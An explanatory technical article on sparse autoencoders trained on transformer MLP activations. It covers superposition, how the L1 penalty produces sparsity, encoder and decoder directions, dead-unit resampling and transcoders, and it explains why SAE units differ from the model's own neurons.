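# Sparse autoencoders on transformer MLP layers: the L1 penalty and why learned units are not the original neurons

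## Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and researchers hope each direction stands for something a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Here the larger network is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and the activity comes from one of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer already has its own units, called neurons. The SAE adds a second set, which people easily confuse with the first.

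### The MLP layer

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds something to that vector. Attention modules move information between tokens, and the MLP layer then processes each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard MLP block as one formula, which is easier to follow in two steps:

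$$\mathbf{x} = \sigma(W_1\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_1), \qquad \Delta\mathbf{h} = W_2\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_2$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream at one token. The up-projection $W_1$ maps it to a longer vector, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. In the simplest case, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is $\mathbf{x}$, the vector of MLP activations. The down-projection $W_2$ maps $\mathbf{x}$ back to the original length to give the MLP output $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, which the layer adds to the residual stream. The biases $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $\mathbf{b}_2$ are constant offsets.

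A neuron is one entry of $\mathbf{x}$. Row $j$ of $W_1$ determines which pattern in the residual stream makes neuron $j$ fire, and column $j$ of $W_2$ is the vector the neuron contributes when it fires. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated variant (SwiGLU) in which each neuron multiplies two projections of $\mathbf{h}$, but a neuron is still one entry with one output column.

Much of the evidence on SAEs and MLP neurons comes from a deliberately tiny language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied in the Anthropic report *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The model is a transformer with one attention block, a 128-dimensional residual stream and one MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons.

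In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the idea of a privileged basis to explain why single entries of $\mathbf{x}$ might be meaningful when nobody expects this of single entries of the residual stream. If we rotate a word embedding or the residual stream and undo the rotation in the weights that come next, the model computes exactly the same thing, so the coordinate axes are arbitrary. We can't do this with the MLP activations, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately and a rotation would change what it computes. The neuron axes therefore form a privileged basis, which encourages features to align with them but doesn't guarantee that they will.

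### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A monosemantic neuron responds to only one recognisable thing, which makes it easy to label. Elhage and colleagues (2022) thought such neurons were rare in large language models. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron that Bricken and colleagues found in the one-layer model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also changes the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts.

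A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and that a neuron might respond to, such as "this text is Korean". Nobody has a fully satisfying definition. Elhage and colleagues had in mind a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admit this is slightly circular.

Their explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. On this view a network represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature corresponds to its own combination of neurons, that is, to a direction in the space of activations:

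$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{g}_i$$

where $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. A neuron that takes part in many of these combinations fires whenever any of them is active, so the texts that excite it look like a jumble.

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A layer can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with each other. When one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too.

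Whether storing more features than dimensions is worth the interference depends on how often features occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

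The pentagon arrangement relies on sparsity. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of about 0.31, while directions two steps apart have a cosine of about −0.81. If one feature is active with strength 1, projecting the stored vector onto the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and applying a ReLU leaves only the correct feature, though at 0.69 instead of 1. If two features that are not neighbours are active together with equal strength, their sum points exactly along the feature between them. The same procedure then returns that inactive feature and misses both active ones, so the scheme needs such collisions to be rare. If each of the five features is independently active on half of all inputs, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs. This falls to 8% if each is active on one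 input in ten, and to about 0.1% at one in a hundred.

The ReLU matters as much as the sparsity. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, study the smallest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

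These results all come from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what generalises to real ones. Polysemantic neurons also do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could keep all its feature directions at right angles, without superposition, and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions are not aligned with the neuron axes.

Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. To explain this, they consider a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires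 for either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions. This persuaded them that redesigning the transformer would not produce monosemantic neurons, and they turned to decomposing an ordinary transformer after training.

### The autoencoder

Decomposing the activations means finding the directions $\mathbf{g}_i$ and, for every activation vector, the strengths $a_i$, with neither known in advance. Even when the directions are known, thousands of strengths must be recovered from 512 numbers, which is possible only because most of the strengths are assumed to be zero. The exact version of the problem is still NP-hard (no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general), so researchers use approximations such as the SAE, which is crude but needs little computation.

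In the notation of Bricken and colleagues, an SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ of length $n$ and computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d$$

The first line is the encoder and the second the decoder. The vector $\mathbf{f}$ has $m$ entries, where $f_i$ is the activation of SAE unit $i$. Row $i$ of the $m \times n$ matrix $W_e$ is that unit's encoder direction. The SAE takes the input's dot product with this direction to compute how strongly the unit fires. Column $i$ of the $n \times m$ matrix $W_d$ is the unit's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the vector it adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ when active. These columns have norm 1, so $f_i$ alone sets the size of the contribution. The bias $\mathbf{b}_e$ sets each unit's threshold, and $\mathbf{b}_d$ is a fixed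 vector that the SAE subtracts at the start and adds back at the end. The decoder columns form the dictionary, which is usually overcomplete, meaning that $m$ is larger than $n$. The SAE that Bricken and colleagues examined most closely has 4,096 units for 512 neurons.

Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise a loss over a large set $X$ of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

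The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $\mathbf{f}$ times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The penalty leaves most SAE units at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the penalty, so their values of $\lambda$ don't carry over directly to code with another convention. Neither term measures whether a unit is meaningful, and the SAE is trained on $\mathbf{x}$ alone, without the text or any information about what the rest of the transformer does with $\mathbf{x}$.

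Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for this problem but preferred the SAE, partly because it can train on billions of examples. Their other reason was that a sufficiently powerful algorithm might extract features from the activations that the transformer itself cannot use. An SAE is a linear map, a ReLU and another linear map, which is nearly the design of an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the transformer.

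### Where the method came from

That loss function descends from a model of vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) represented small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of learned basis functions. They minimised the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the weights, and one of the penalties they tried was the absolute value, which is the L1 penalty. The learned basis functions were mostly small, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. The procedure allowed for more basis functions than input dimensions, and Olshausen and Field (1997) focused on that case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*. Their method found the weights by running a separate optimisation for each image, whereas an SAE computes them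 in one pass through its encoder.

In December 2022, a few months after the toy-model paper, Lee Sharkey and two co-workers at the AI safety company Conjecture took the step to language models in an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They tested the method on artificial data by drawing random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, adding up a few at a time, and training an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the sums alone. With a suitable penalty, the decoder directions came close to the original ones. This mildly surprised the team, who had thought it quite possible that the autoencoder would reconstruct the data well from some other set of directions. The results on the MLP activations of a small six-layer transformer were less clear. The diagnostic plots looked too different from the toy ones for the team to tell whether they had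 found real features. Sharkey later called these results underwhelming and suspected too little training.

Two papers followed in the autumn of 2023, a few weeks apart. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, built directly on the Conjecture work, and Sharkey supervised the project. They worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and used the same vector for each SAE unit's encoder and decoder directions. Bricken and colleagues, working in parallel, let the two directions differ and trained on MLP activations. Their paper is more useful on neurons because the residual stream has no privileged basis, so we would expect directions learned there not to match any coordinate axis.

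### Two sets of units, one name

An SAE is a small network with a hidden layer, and people usually call the units of a hidden layer neurons. Bricken and colleagues also use the word for SAE units when they write of "autoencoder neurons", "dead neurons" that never fire, and "neuron resampling" to revive them. Their labels distinguish the two. A/neurons/32 is neuron 32 of the transformer they call A, while A/1/2357 is unit 2357 of an SAE trained on that transformer. Below, "neuron" means a unit of the transformer's MLP layer, and "SAE unit" means a unit of the SAE's hidden layer.

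SAE unit 12 does not correspond to neuron 12, even when the SAE has exactly as many units as the layer has neurons. We can exchange units 12 and 40 in a trained SAE by swapping two rows of $W_e$, two entries of $\mathbf{b}_e$ and two columns of $W_d$. The reconstruction and the penalty stay the same, so the loss does too. Which direction ends up at number 12 therefore depends on the random starting weights. Cunningham and colleagues call the ordering of their dictionary arbitrary. To allow for this when scoring their toy experiment, the Conjecture team compared each true direction with the closest learned direction, regardless of its position in the list.

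Neuron 12 appears in the SAE as a coordinate rather than a learned unit. It is the twelfth entry of the input $\mathbf{x}$ and of the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. Each decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ also has one entry per neuron, and its twelfth entry is the amount that SAE unit $i$ adds to the reconstructed value of neuron 12 when the unit has activation 1.

The useful test is whether any SAE unit points along any neuron, since comparing the two sets by number is pointless. For an SAE on MLP activations, the direction of neuron $j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Decoder directions have length 1, so the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{d}_i$ and neuron $j$ is the $j$-th entry of $\mathbf{d}_i$. A unit therefore points along a neuron when its column of $W_d$ has a single entry close to 1.

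An SAE unit can match a single neuron. ReLU activations are never negative, so an SAE with one unit per neuron, each passing its neuron's value through, would reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$ without error. Bricken and colleagues checked for neuron matches in the handful of SAE units they studied in detail, and allowed that some other units might align with neurons. Transcoders, a related method in which the sparse units predict an MLP layer's output from its input, do produce such matches. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a distinct cluster of learned units, in most of the transcoders it covers, whose encoder and decoder directions both line up with the same neuron.

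## Choosing the activations and setting up the autoencoder

In reports of SAE training, "MLP outputs" can mean either the MLP activations $\mathbf{x}$, before the down-projection $W_2$, or the MLP output $\Delta\mathbf{h}$, after it. A neuron is represented quite differently in the two spaces, so the choice matters when comparing SAE units with neurons.

### Activations or output

The neuron axes form a privileged basis in the space of MLP activations because a general rotation would change what the layer computes. For example, with two neurons, the ReLU turns the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). Now suppose we rotate the vector by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate it back afterwards. The first rotation gives (√2, 0), the ReLU leaves this unchanged because neither entry is negative, and the reverse rotation gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Renumbering the neurons doesn't change what the layer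 computes, and neither does multiplying one by a positive constant and dividing its output column by the same constant.

The MLP output $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ is added to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so no single entry of $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ has special status. Neuron $j$ appears in this space as column $j$ of $W_2$, which usually has non-zero entries everywhere. To check whether an SAE unit matches a neuron, we have to compare the unit's decoder direction with the columns of $W_2$. There are more columns than dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to each other, and a unit that matches one neuron will partly match others.

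Training on the activations has a drawback, which Neel Nanda pointed out after repeating Bricken and colleagues' experiment on another one-layer model. His model has 2,048 neurons and a 512-dimensional residual stream, so $W_2$ maps at least 1,536 dimensions of the activation space, or 75%, to zero. These dimensions make up the null space of $W_2$, and activity in them cannot directly affect the rest of the model. The ratio is the same in Bricken and colleagues' model, which has 512 neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

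Every neuron can still affect the MLP output, even with a null space this large. Suppose two neurons have identical, nonzero output columns. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so that combined change lies in the null space, although changing either neuron alone would change the output. An SAE trained on the activations still has to reconstruct the difference between the two neurons, because the squared error counts every entry of $\mathbf{x}$ equally.

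An SAE trained on the MLP output doesn't waste capacity this way. Its input is also a quarter as long in these models, so it needs about a quarter of the weights for the same number of units. Nanda guessed that the down-projection wouldn't change the features much and thought the output was probably the better choice, though he had already trained his own SAEs on the activations.

The reason to train on the activations is that each dimension is a neuron, so we can compare SAE units with neurons directly. We can still multiply each decoder direction by $W_2$ to find out what the unit adds to the residual stream. If we train on the MLP output instead, we can't recover the activations, because many different activation vectors give the same output. I think this outweighs the wasted capacity when we're asking whether SAE units are neurons, but someone who only wants to know what the layer passes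 on to the rest of the model has good reason to choose the output.

### What researchers train on

Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the MLP's hidden activations, while Cunningham and colleagues mainly used the residual stream. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), the MLP output had become the usual choice for an SAE on an MLP layer by 2024.

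The large open collections of SAEs follow the same pattern. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) covers every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models at three sites: the attention outputs, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers the same three sites in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and adds transcoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers these sites in five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, and also adds transcoders. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covers only the residual stream, in seven Qwen models.

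None of these collections includes SAEs on MLP activations, so we can't find neurons by checking for a decoder column with one large entry. Comparing decoder directions with the columns of $W_2$ takes an extra step for the two Gemma collections. Gemma models normalise the MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, and Lieberum and colleagues recorded the vector after normalisation. The normalisation divides the whole vector by its size, which differs from token to token, and then multiplies each entry by its own learned constant. A neuron's direction in the recorded vectors is its column of $W_2$ with each entry multiplied by the corresponding constant, so comparing decoder directions with the raw columns would understate how well they match.

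### Transcoders

A transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output from its input. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, with $\mathbf{h}$ now standing for the layer's input after any normalisation, it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{h}) = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \Delta\mathbf{h} - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{h}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert_1 .$$

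An SAE on the MLP output has nearly the same equations as the transcoder, but both its input and its reconstruction target are $\Delta\mathbf{h}$. It can therefore describe the layer's output but not how the layer computed it, whereas the transcoder must approximate that computation. The transcoder's hidden layer is usually much wider than the residual stream, and the penalty keeps most of its units inactive.

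A transcoder unit's encoder direction is in the same space as the rows of $W_1$, and its decoder direction is in the same space as the columns of $W_2$. To copy neuron $j$, the unit has to match both row $j$ and column $j$. For a layer of ReLU neurons, a transcoder that copied every neuron would predict the output perfectly, though its sparsity penalty might be large. In a model with gated neurons, such as Llama 3, an exact copy is impossible because each neuron multiplies two projections and a ReLU unit uses only one.

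Two variants are common. The skip transcoders in *Gemma Scope 2* add a learned linear map from the input to the output, so the sparse units don't have to model the linear part of the layer's behavior. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a cross-layer transcoder as reading the inputs of MLP layers and learning to predict contributions to the outputs of those layers and all later MLP layers.

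### The training recipe

Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They recorded the MLP activations on 250 tokens from each passage and shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors so that each batch came from many passages. They trained the autoencoder for a million steps of 8,192 vectors each, about 8.2 billion in all, and used no vector twice. They found that more data made the units subjectively "sharper" and easier to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues trained on only 10 million tokens, according to *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, a blog post by a member of their team.

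The SAEs ranged from 512 units, one per neuron, to 131,072 units, an expansion factor of 256. The most closely studied SAE, with 4,096 units, has about 4.2 million weights, compared with 131,072 in the MLP layer itself.

The encoder subtracts a bias $\mathbf{b}_d$ from the activations, and the decoder adds it back. Bricken and colleagues initialized this bias to the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. The units then only have to represent how a token's activations differ from a typical vector. This matters for ReLU activations, which are never negative and so have an average well away from the origin. In tests on artificial data, the SAE did not give the results they expected until they added the bias to both the encoder and the decoder.

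They also kept every decoder direction at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the L1 penalty just by shrinking its activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. At first they reset the lengths after each training step. This discarded part of each update, but the optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, and these didn't account for the discarded part. The loss fell slightly when they removed the part of the gradient that would change the lengths and passed only the rest to Adam.

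Bricken and colleagues say that theory and experiments support these choices, but they give only intuitions and anecdotal evidence for each one. They didn't compare them rigorously because they introduced the changes at different times and the changes can affect one another. Both Gemma collections still kept the shared bias and fixed the lengths of the decoder directions during training. In contrast, He and colleagues let the lengths vary and rescaled the directions to length 1 afterwards, as did the recipe in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

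### Why the encoder and decoder directions differ

Cunningham and colleagues tied each unit's encoder and decoder directions, while Bricken and colleagues let them differ because detecting a feature is a different task from representing it. The difference is clearest when two features have overlapping directions.

Let feature 1 have direction $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ and feature 2 have direction $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$. Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. Suppose only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, so the activation vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$. If unit 1 detects feature 1 by taking the dot product with $\mathbf{d}_1$, its output is 0.8 even though feature 1 is absent. If it uses $\mathbf{e}_1 = (1, -\tfrac{4}{3})$ instead, the dot product with $\mathbf{d}_1$ is 1 and the dot product with $\mathbf{d}_2$ is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$, so its output equals the strength of feature 1 whether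 or not feature 2 is present. When the unit fires, it should still add $\mathbf{d}_1$ to the reconstruction, because that is what feature 1 contributes to the activations.

The cosine between $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_1$ is 0.6, so the best direction for detecting the feature is far from the direction that represents it. The two would be the same if all the features were orthogonal, but features in superposition can't all be. With thousands of features in 512 dimensions, no encoder direction can be orthogonal to all the other features, so the encoder can only reduce interference. The unit's threshold can cut off what remains if it is small.

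Trained SAEs use different encoder and decoder directions for the same unit. Bricken and colleagues describe three units that respond to different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The units' decoder directions are very similar, but their encoder directions are further apart, which helps to distinguish the three kinds. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine between a unit's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5. Two random directions in his 2,048-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the two are clearly related but far from equal.

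However, one of Cunningham's co-authors argues in the discussion under *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* that tying the encoder and decoder weights makes ablations, experiments that remove a unit's contribution, easier to understand. Suppose a unit has encoder direction $\mathbf{e}$, decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ and activation $a$. Leaving biases aside, if we subtract $a\mathbf{d}$ from the input and run the SAE again, the unit's new activation is $a(1 - \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d})$. This is zero when $\mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{d} = 1$, which always holds for tied vectors of length 1 but holds for untied vectors only in special cases, such as the example above.

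Most later SAEs leave the encoder and decoder weights untied. Both Gemma collections and the SAEs of He and colleagues start with the encoder as a copy of the decoder, then let the two diverge. Anyone comparing an untied SAE with neurons therefore has to check both the encoder and decoder directions of each unit, because a unit whose decoder direction points along a neuron may not fire when that neuron does.

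### Dead and ultra-rare units

An SAE unit is dead if it doesn't fire on any input in a large sample. When a unit doesn't fire, it adds nothing to the reconstruction, and the ReLU passes no gradient back to its encoder. Training therefore can't directly improve a dead unit, so it usually stays dead.

Bricken and colleagues also found units that almost never fire. They plotted how often each unit fired and saw two separate groups in many SAEs. In one example, units in the rarer group typically fired on about one token in 10 million, and those in the more active group on about one in 100,000. Almost all the units in the more active group seemed interpretable, but almost none of the ultra-rare ones did. A count of dead units alone therefore understates how much of an SAE is useless. With longer training, more of the ultra-rare units died.

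To bring dead units back into use, they resampled them as follows:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find every unit that has not fired in the last 12,500 steps, or about 100 million vectors.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activation vectors.
3. Give each vector a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss, which favours the vectors that the SAE reconstructs worst.
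4. For each dead unit, draw one vector this way, scale it to length 1 and use it as the new decoder direction.
5. Scale the same vector to a fifth of the average encoder length among living units, use it as the new encoder direction, and set the unit's encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for all the weights and biases that changed.

The short encoder vector makes a revived unit fire only weakly at first, and only on inputs like the one it came from, so it doesn't disturb the rest of the SAE much. This resampling worked better than leaving dead units alone or giving them new random weights. It still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training diverge.

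A unit revived by resampling starts as a copy of one token's whole activation vector, spread over all the neurons that fired on that token. It therefore rarely starts on a single neuron, though training may later move it onto one.

Nanda used a simpler method. None of his units were dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. The encoder directions of these rare units were almost all the same, though their decoder directions varied, and on one input 95% of them fired together. A second SAE with a different random seed learned the same encoder direction, which suggested that the direction reflected something real in the transformer, but he couldn't work out what it meant.

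Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) offered an explanation for the ultra-rare units. These units put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Suppose such a neuron is nearly always at 0 and its entry in $\mathbf{b}_d$ is 0.1. After $\mathbf{b}_d$ is subtracted, the encoder's input from that neuron is −0.1 on almost every token. A positive weight on that input lowers the unit's activation by a nearly constant amount, just as a negative bias would. Whenever training pushes a unit to fire less, it lowers the unit's real bias and increases these weights. Useful units have the same weights but also large weights on other neurons. On this account, the ultra-rare units never learned a useful decoder direction, and the L1 penalty gradually removed everything except these bias-like weights.

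This would make the shared direction a side effect of the bias and the penalty, and it explains why the same direction appeared again with a new random seed. Anthropic confirmed some of its implications on larger models, but asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Later methods try to keep units alive without replacing them. One is an auxiliary loss that trains dead units to reconstruct the error left by the other units. The Qwen Team used it and reported negligible numbers of dead units in almost all their SAEs. But it doesn't always solve the problem. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), some SAEs that allowed very few active units still had many that counted as dead, although these fired occasionally. He et al. didn't need the auxiliary loss. They began training with as many units allowed to fire as the input has dimensions,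 and gradually lowered the number over the first 10% of training. Anthropic's 2025 recipe sets the starting biases so that about 10,000 units fire on each input, and adds a small penalty on units that don't fire.

A unit can also be dead before training starts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to activations whose average is large compared with their variation from token to token. A unit whose random starting direction points away from the average gets a large negative input every time, and no token can make it fire. They measure the problem with $\gamma = \lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert / \lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert$, where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ holds the standard deviation of each entry. For a test on 100,000 vectors, they predict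 that the share of units dead at the start for this reason is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-4.26/\gamma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about one unit in 100,000 at $\gamma = 1$, 20% at $\gamma = 5$ and 39% at $\gamma = 15$, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the actual share was 0.82.

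Subtracting the average from the data before training removes the problem. Simon and colleagues' main experiments used SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest units, and subtracting the average cut the share of units dead at the start from 98% to under 5% for the protein model AlphaFold3. Bricken and colleagues did much the same thing by starting $\mathbf{b}_d$ at the geometric median, so the problem probably isn't why their units died. It also doesn't seem to be severe in most language models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without any dead units on every language model they tried, while for many protein and vision models most units stayed dead even in the best configuration.

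## How the L1 penalty leaves few units active

A useful unit should be off on most tokens, but not on every token like a dead unit. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, the L1 penalty enforces this sparsity. A single unit is enough to show how penalizing the size of activations can make them exactly zero.

### One unit

Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and the SAE has one unit with a decoder direction of length 1, so that the reconstruction is simply the unit's activation $f$. The loss is

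$$(x-f)^2+\lambda f, \qquad f\ge 0.$$

Its slope with respect to $f$ is $-2(x-f)+\lambda$, which is zero at $f = x-\lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, that value is negative, and a ReLU unit can't produce it. The slope is then positive for every allowed $f$, so any activation at all raises the loss and the best choice is zero. Both cases fit in one formula, which statisticians call soft thresholding:

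$$f=\max\left(0,\ x-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda=1$, an input of 3 becomes 2.5 and an input of 0.4 becomes exactly 0.

Unlike the L1 penalty, a penalty on the square of the activation shrinks every input by the same proportion, so no positive input reaches zero. Minimising $(x-f)^2+\lambda f^2$ gives $f=x/(1+\lambda)$, so with $\lambda=1$ the same two inputs become 1.5 and 0.2.

The two penalties differ in their slope near zero. Raising $f$ slightly above zero reduces the squared error at a rate of $2x$. The L1 penalty grows at the rate $\lambda$ however small $f$ is, so for a weak input any activation raises the loss. The squared penalty grows at the rate $2\lambda f$, which vanishes as $f$ approaches zero, so a tiny activation always lowers the loss.

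What researchers usually want to keep small is L0, the number of active units. We could put a fixed price $\lambda$ on each active unit, whatever its strength. Leaving the unit off then costs $x^2$ in error, and switching it on at full strength costs $\lambda$, so the unit should fire only when $x$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For $\lambda=1$:

| Penalty | Best activation | $x=3$ | $x=0.8$ | $x=0.4$ |
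|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x$ | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Squared | $x/(1+\lambda)$ | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L1 | $\max(0, x-\lambda/2)$ | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| L0 | $x$ if $x>\sqrt{\lambda}$, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The L0 penalty, which counts active units, removes weak activations and leaves strong ones alone, but gradient descent can't use it directly. Lowering an activation from 2 to 1.9 doesn't change the count, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. For this reason, the standard practice described in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) is to train with L1 and use L0 only to evaluate the result. L1 has a usable slope at every positive activation and still produces exact zeros.

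### From the formula to a real encoder

An encoder with weight 1 and bias $-\lambda/2$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\lambda/2)$, which is exactly the soft threshold, so training only has to learn the negative bias.

Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, analysed how a penalty leaves few units active. An autoencoder computes its activations from weights shared by all examples, so the penalty has to act through those weights. Arpit and colleagues first explain why the bias matters. If the data average zero and a unit has no bias, its pre-activation (the value before the ReLU) also averages zero. The unit can then be off on most examples only if its pre-activation is far above zero on the rest, and the length of its weight vector limits how high the pre-activation can go.

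They then prove that a penalty which grows with a unit's average activation lowers its average pre-activation at the next training step, if the coefficient is large enough. The L1 penalty on ReLU units is one such penalty. Its slope with respect to a unit's bias is $\lambda$ times the fraction of inputs on which the unit fires, so it pushes down hardest on the units that fire most often. The ReLU turns negative pre-activations into exact zeros, whereas a smooth alternative such as softplus would only bring them close to zero.

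The proof assumes that the data has mean zero and uncorrelated entries of equal variance, that reconstruction errors are Gaussian, and that the encoder and decoder weights are tied. MLP activations meet few of these conditions, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect, but we can't use it to predict how many units will stay active.

The one-unit formula carries over exactly if the decoder directions are at right angles. The squared error then splits into a separate term for each unit, and $x$ becomes the dot product of the input with that unit's direction. When directions overlap, the best activation of each unit depends on the others. Ignoring the decoder bias, it satisfies

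$$f_i=\max\Big(0,\ \mathbf{d}_i\cdot\big(\mathbf{x}-\textstyle\sum_{j\neq i}f_j\mathbf{d}_j\big)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Big).$$

The threshold is still $\lambda/2$, but it now applies to the part of the input that the other units leave unexplained. With the directions $\mathbf{d}_1=(1,0)$ and $\mathbf{d}_2=(0.8,0.6)$ from the earlier example, suppose only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, and $\lambda=0.2$. The best activation of unit 2 is 0.9, which leaves $0.1\,\mathbf{d}_2$ unexplained. The dot product of this remainder with $\mathbf{d}_1$ is 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1, so unit 1 should stay off. An encoder that took the input's dot products with the decoder directions and subtracted 0.1 would turn on both units, at 0.7 and 0.9.

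Finding the best activations for thousands of overlapping units means solving all these equations together. The SAE's encoder has only one matrix multiplication and one ReLU to do this, and Bricken and colleagues describe it as a linear approximation to more powerful sparse coding algorithms. Encoder directions that tilt away from competing features partly account for the overlap. The soft threshold is therefore a good guide to what the penalty encourages, but a trained SAE won't reproduce it exactly.

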